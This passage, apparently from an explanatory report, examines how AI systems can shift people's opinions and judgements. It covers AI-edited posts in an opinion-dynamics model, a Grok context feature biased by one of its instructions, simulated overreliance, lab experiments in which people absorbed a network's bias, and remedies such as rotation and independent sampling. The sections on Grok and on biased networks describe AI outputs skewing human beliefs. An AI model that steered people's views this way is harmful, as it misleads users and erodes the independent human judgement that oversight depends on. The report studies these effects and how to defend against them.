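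The researchers added this editing to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with λ as the weight of a person's initial opinion, or stubbornness. Before others see an opinion x, the AI turns it into mx + (1 − m)ν, which moves it a fraction 1 − m of the way towards the AI's neutral point ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the average opinion ends up shifted by

(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

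times the bias that the AI would introduce by editing everyone's initial opinion once. Suppose the average starts at 0.4, ν is 0.8, and each edit covers 10% of the distance to ν. Editing everyone once would shift the average by 0.04. The table shows the final shift.

| Stubbornness λ | Multiple of the one-off bias | Final shift in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
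| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Stubbornness limits the shift because people's initial opinions count again in every round. If nobody were stubborn, everyone would end up at ν, however light the edits. Stubbornness therefore has some of the same effect as g in the caffeine calculation, but it also preserves people's initial errors.

In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias when 60% of users had the AI edit their posts. The researchers drew the users' opinions and stubbornness at random, so the result shows that amplification can be large, but not how large it has been on any actual platform.

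A platform's instructions can also create a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X in which the model Grok adds context to posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. Most of the difference came from a single instruction that told Grok, among other things, to challenge mainstream narratives. When the researchers removed that instruction, they detected no significant bias.

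Edited posts are a particular problem for an agent that needs human input. Software that labels each text by its author would count them as human, even though part of the opinion they express came from a model, possibly the one that runs the agent.

### When people stop checking

The anchor in the caffeine calculation depends on g, people's own contact with the truth. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates how a population could lose that contact. In every round, each of 400 simulated people solves a task alone, accepts an AI's answer unchecked, or checks the AI's answer. They learn the AI's true quality only by checking, because unchecked answers look better than they are. A setting s, for "social proof", makes accepting unchecked answers more attractive to people whose contacts do it too.

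With a poor AI and hard tasks, people checked 29% of the time when s was 0 and 0.2% of the time when it was 0.6. Overreliance, which weights unchecked answers by how wrong they are, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Letting people learn from each other's results, by itself, made their trust in the AI more uniform but left average overreliance at about 0.30.

With s = 0.3, people checked 4% of the time. If g fell in proportion, from 0.05 to about 0.007, the caffeine agent's error would rise from 0.12 to 0.62. Biswas tried three remedies with s = 0.3. The table's last column gives the average loss compared with always making the best choice.

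| Remedy | How often people check | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| People can see when others check | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social proof is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking easier helped little because people still copied contacts who didn't check. The comparison gives visible checking an advantage, though, because the simulation set the strength of its influence at 1.0, more than three times that of the social proof it had to overcome. At lower strengths, the recovery was only partial. Biswas offers these results as hypotheses to test on real people, not as forecasts.

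### People who answered before the AI did

Experiments show that people can absorb an AI's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

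The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias added, it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it chose "sad" every time. A model trained on human answers can therefore turn a small bias that many people share into a large one, especially on questions people find hard.

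Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. Before working with it, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their mind. The share of "sad" among the answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People who instead saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

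The label "AI" accounted for part of the effect. The share of "sad" answers reached only 55.3% when the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, and 54.6% when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

In another task, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Thirty trials with an algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points on average. A separate group that worked with it for longer showed a bias of about 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same, so asking people whether they have stayed independent is a poor test.

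Even people who don't consult an AI can pick up its bias. Glickman and Sharot showed participants pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants were asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and they chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards.

These experiments all tested quick judgements with little at stake, and how long the effects last is still unknown. They are good evidence that c is above zero, but we can't use them to estimate c for beliefs that people have held for years.

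### Rating the same idea twice

Experts' standards may also shift while they work with AI, but the evidence is weaker. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, they rated six ideas generated by AI and one written by people. The human idea was the same both times, but they weren't told it would return. Each researcher gave each idea nine ratings on each occasion, for a total of 7,938.

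The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but this could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings were only moderately consistent, and a single person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that the person had really changed their mind. The relative importance of qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

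Between the two occasions, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, which was also within the range of chance. The study therefore can't show that the tuning improved the ideas, or that AI caused any drift, because no comparison group rated only human ideas.

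Asking people an old question again is still useful. If the caffeine agent and its people drift together, comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it, but repeating the question would show that the people's answers have changed. If the question has a known answer, it would also show whether they had moved away from the truth. This method takes little extra work from each person but needs many people. An 80% chance of detecting an average change as small as the one at Duke would require about 200 participants.

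### Ways to protect independence

Experiments have tested two possible protections, at least over short periods: having people judge before they see the AI's answer, and exposing them to accurate answers. The calculations in this section give a rough idea of the benefit of rotation and random sampling.

Asking people to judge before they see the agent's answer to a question records what they thought before that answer could influence them. But Glickman and Sharot's participants judged first in every trial, and their first answers still became biased. The method works best for people who have had little previous contact with the agent, and the operator has to use their first answer, not a revised one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed images alone and then again with AI advice. Their final estimates gave the advice almost as much weight as their own earlier judgement,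 and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

Human advisers can have a similar influence to AI. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave weights of 0.65 and 0.55 to advice from two AI systems, and 0.55 to advice from a human expert. An operator who wants independent answers should therefore also collect them before people talk to each other. The drawback is that people work more slowly and without help, even when the AI would have made them more accurate.

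*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people often discounted advice that was far from their first judgement, though clinicians in another study moved towards an algorithm even when they strongly disagreed with it. Discounting such advice might protect people from an agent that is suddenly very wrong. It would do little against an agent that drifts slowly and gradually shifts people's beliefs along with its own, because the agent's advice would always be close to what they already believe.

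Rotation means replacing people before the agent has influenced them much. Suppose the caffeine agent's people have no contact with the truth, but in each cycle the operator replaces 5% of them with newcomers who are right on average. The agent's error then settles at 0.116, almost the same as with g = 0.05 and no rotation. Each person serves for 20 cycles on average, which is nearly three weeks if the agent updates daily but less than a day if it updates hourly. The operator has to keep finding and training newcomers, and loses people who have learned to recognise the agent's mistakes. Rotation helps little if the newcomers have already used the same agent elsewhere.

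Random sampling keeps out self-selected promoters like those active on Moltbook. But if the whole population shares an error, a random sample will share it too, and with a correlation of 0.2, enlarging the sample soon stops helping. Sampling from groups that use different AI systems, or none, would be better. If 100 people came from ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between groups, they would count as about 36 independent people, compared with 4.8 if the correlation were 0.2 among all 100. Groups this independent are hard to find, and people chosen at random may know little about the subject.

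Contact with measured outcomes increases g directly, so it can also correct errors people had before they interacted with the agent. Doubling g from 0.05 to 0.10 would reduce the caffeine agent's error from 0.12 to 0.08. Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm is a partial test of this approach. It always showed people the right answer, and people's own later estimates improved.

People must also be willing to act on what they know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants paid for accuracy were more likely to override AI advice. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which combining explanations with guided reflection made people rely less on wrong advice and decide more accurately.

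Measuring outcomes can be expensive and slow. A study of caffeine's long-term effects takes decades, and the agent may update its beliefs thousands of times before the results arrive. Questions of value may have no outcome to measure. For these, an operator could keep a separate panel of people who don't use the agent, but they would have to go without its help and might still read posts the agent has written or edited.
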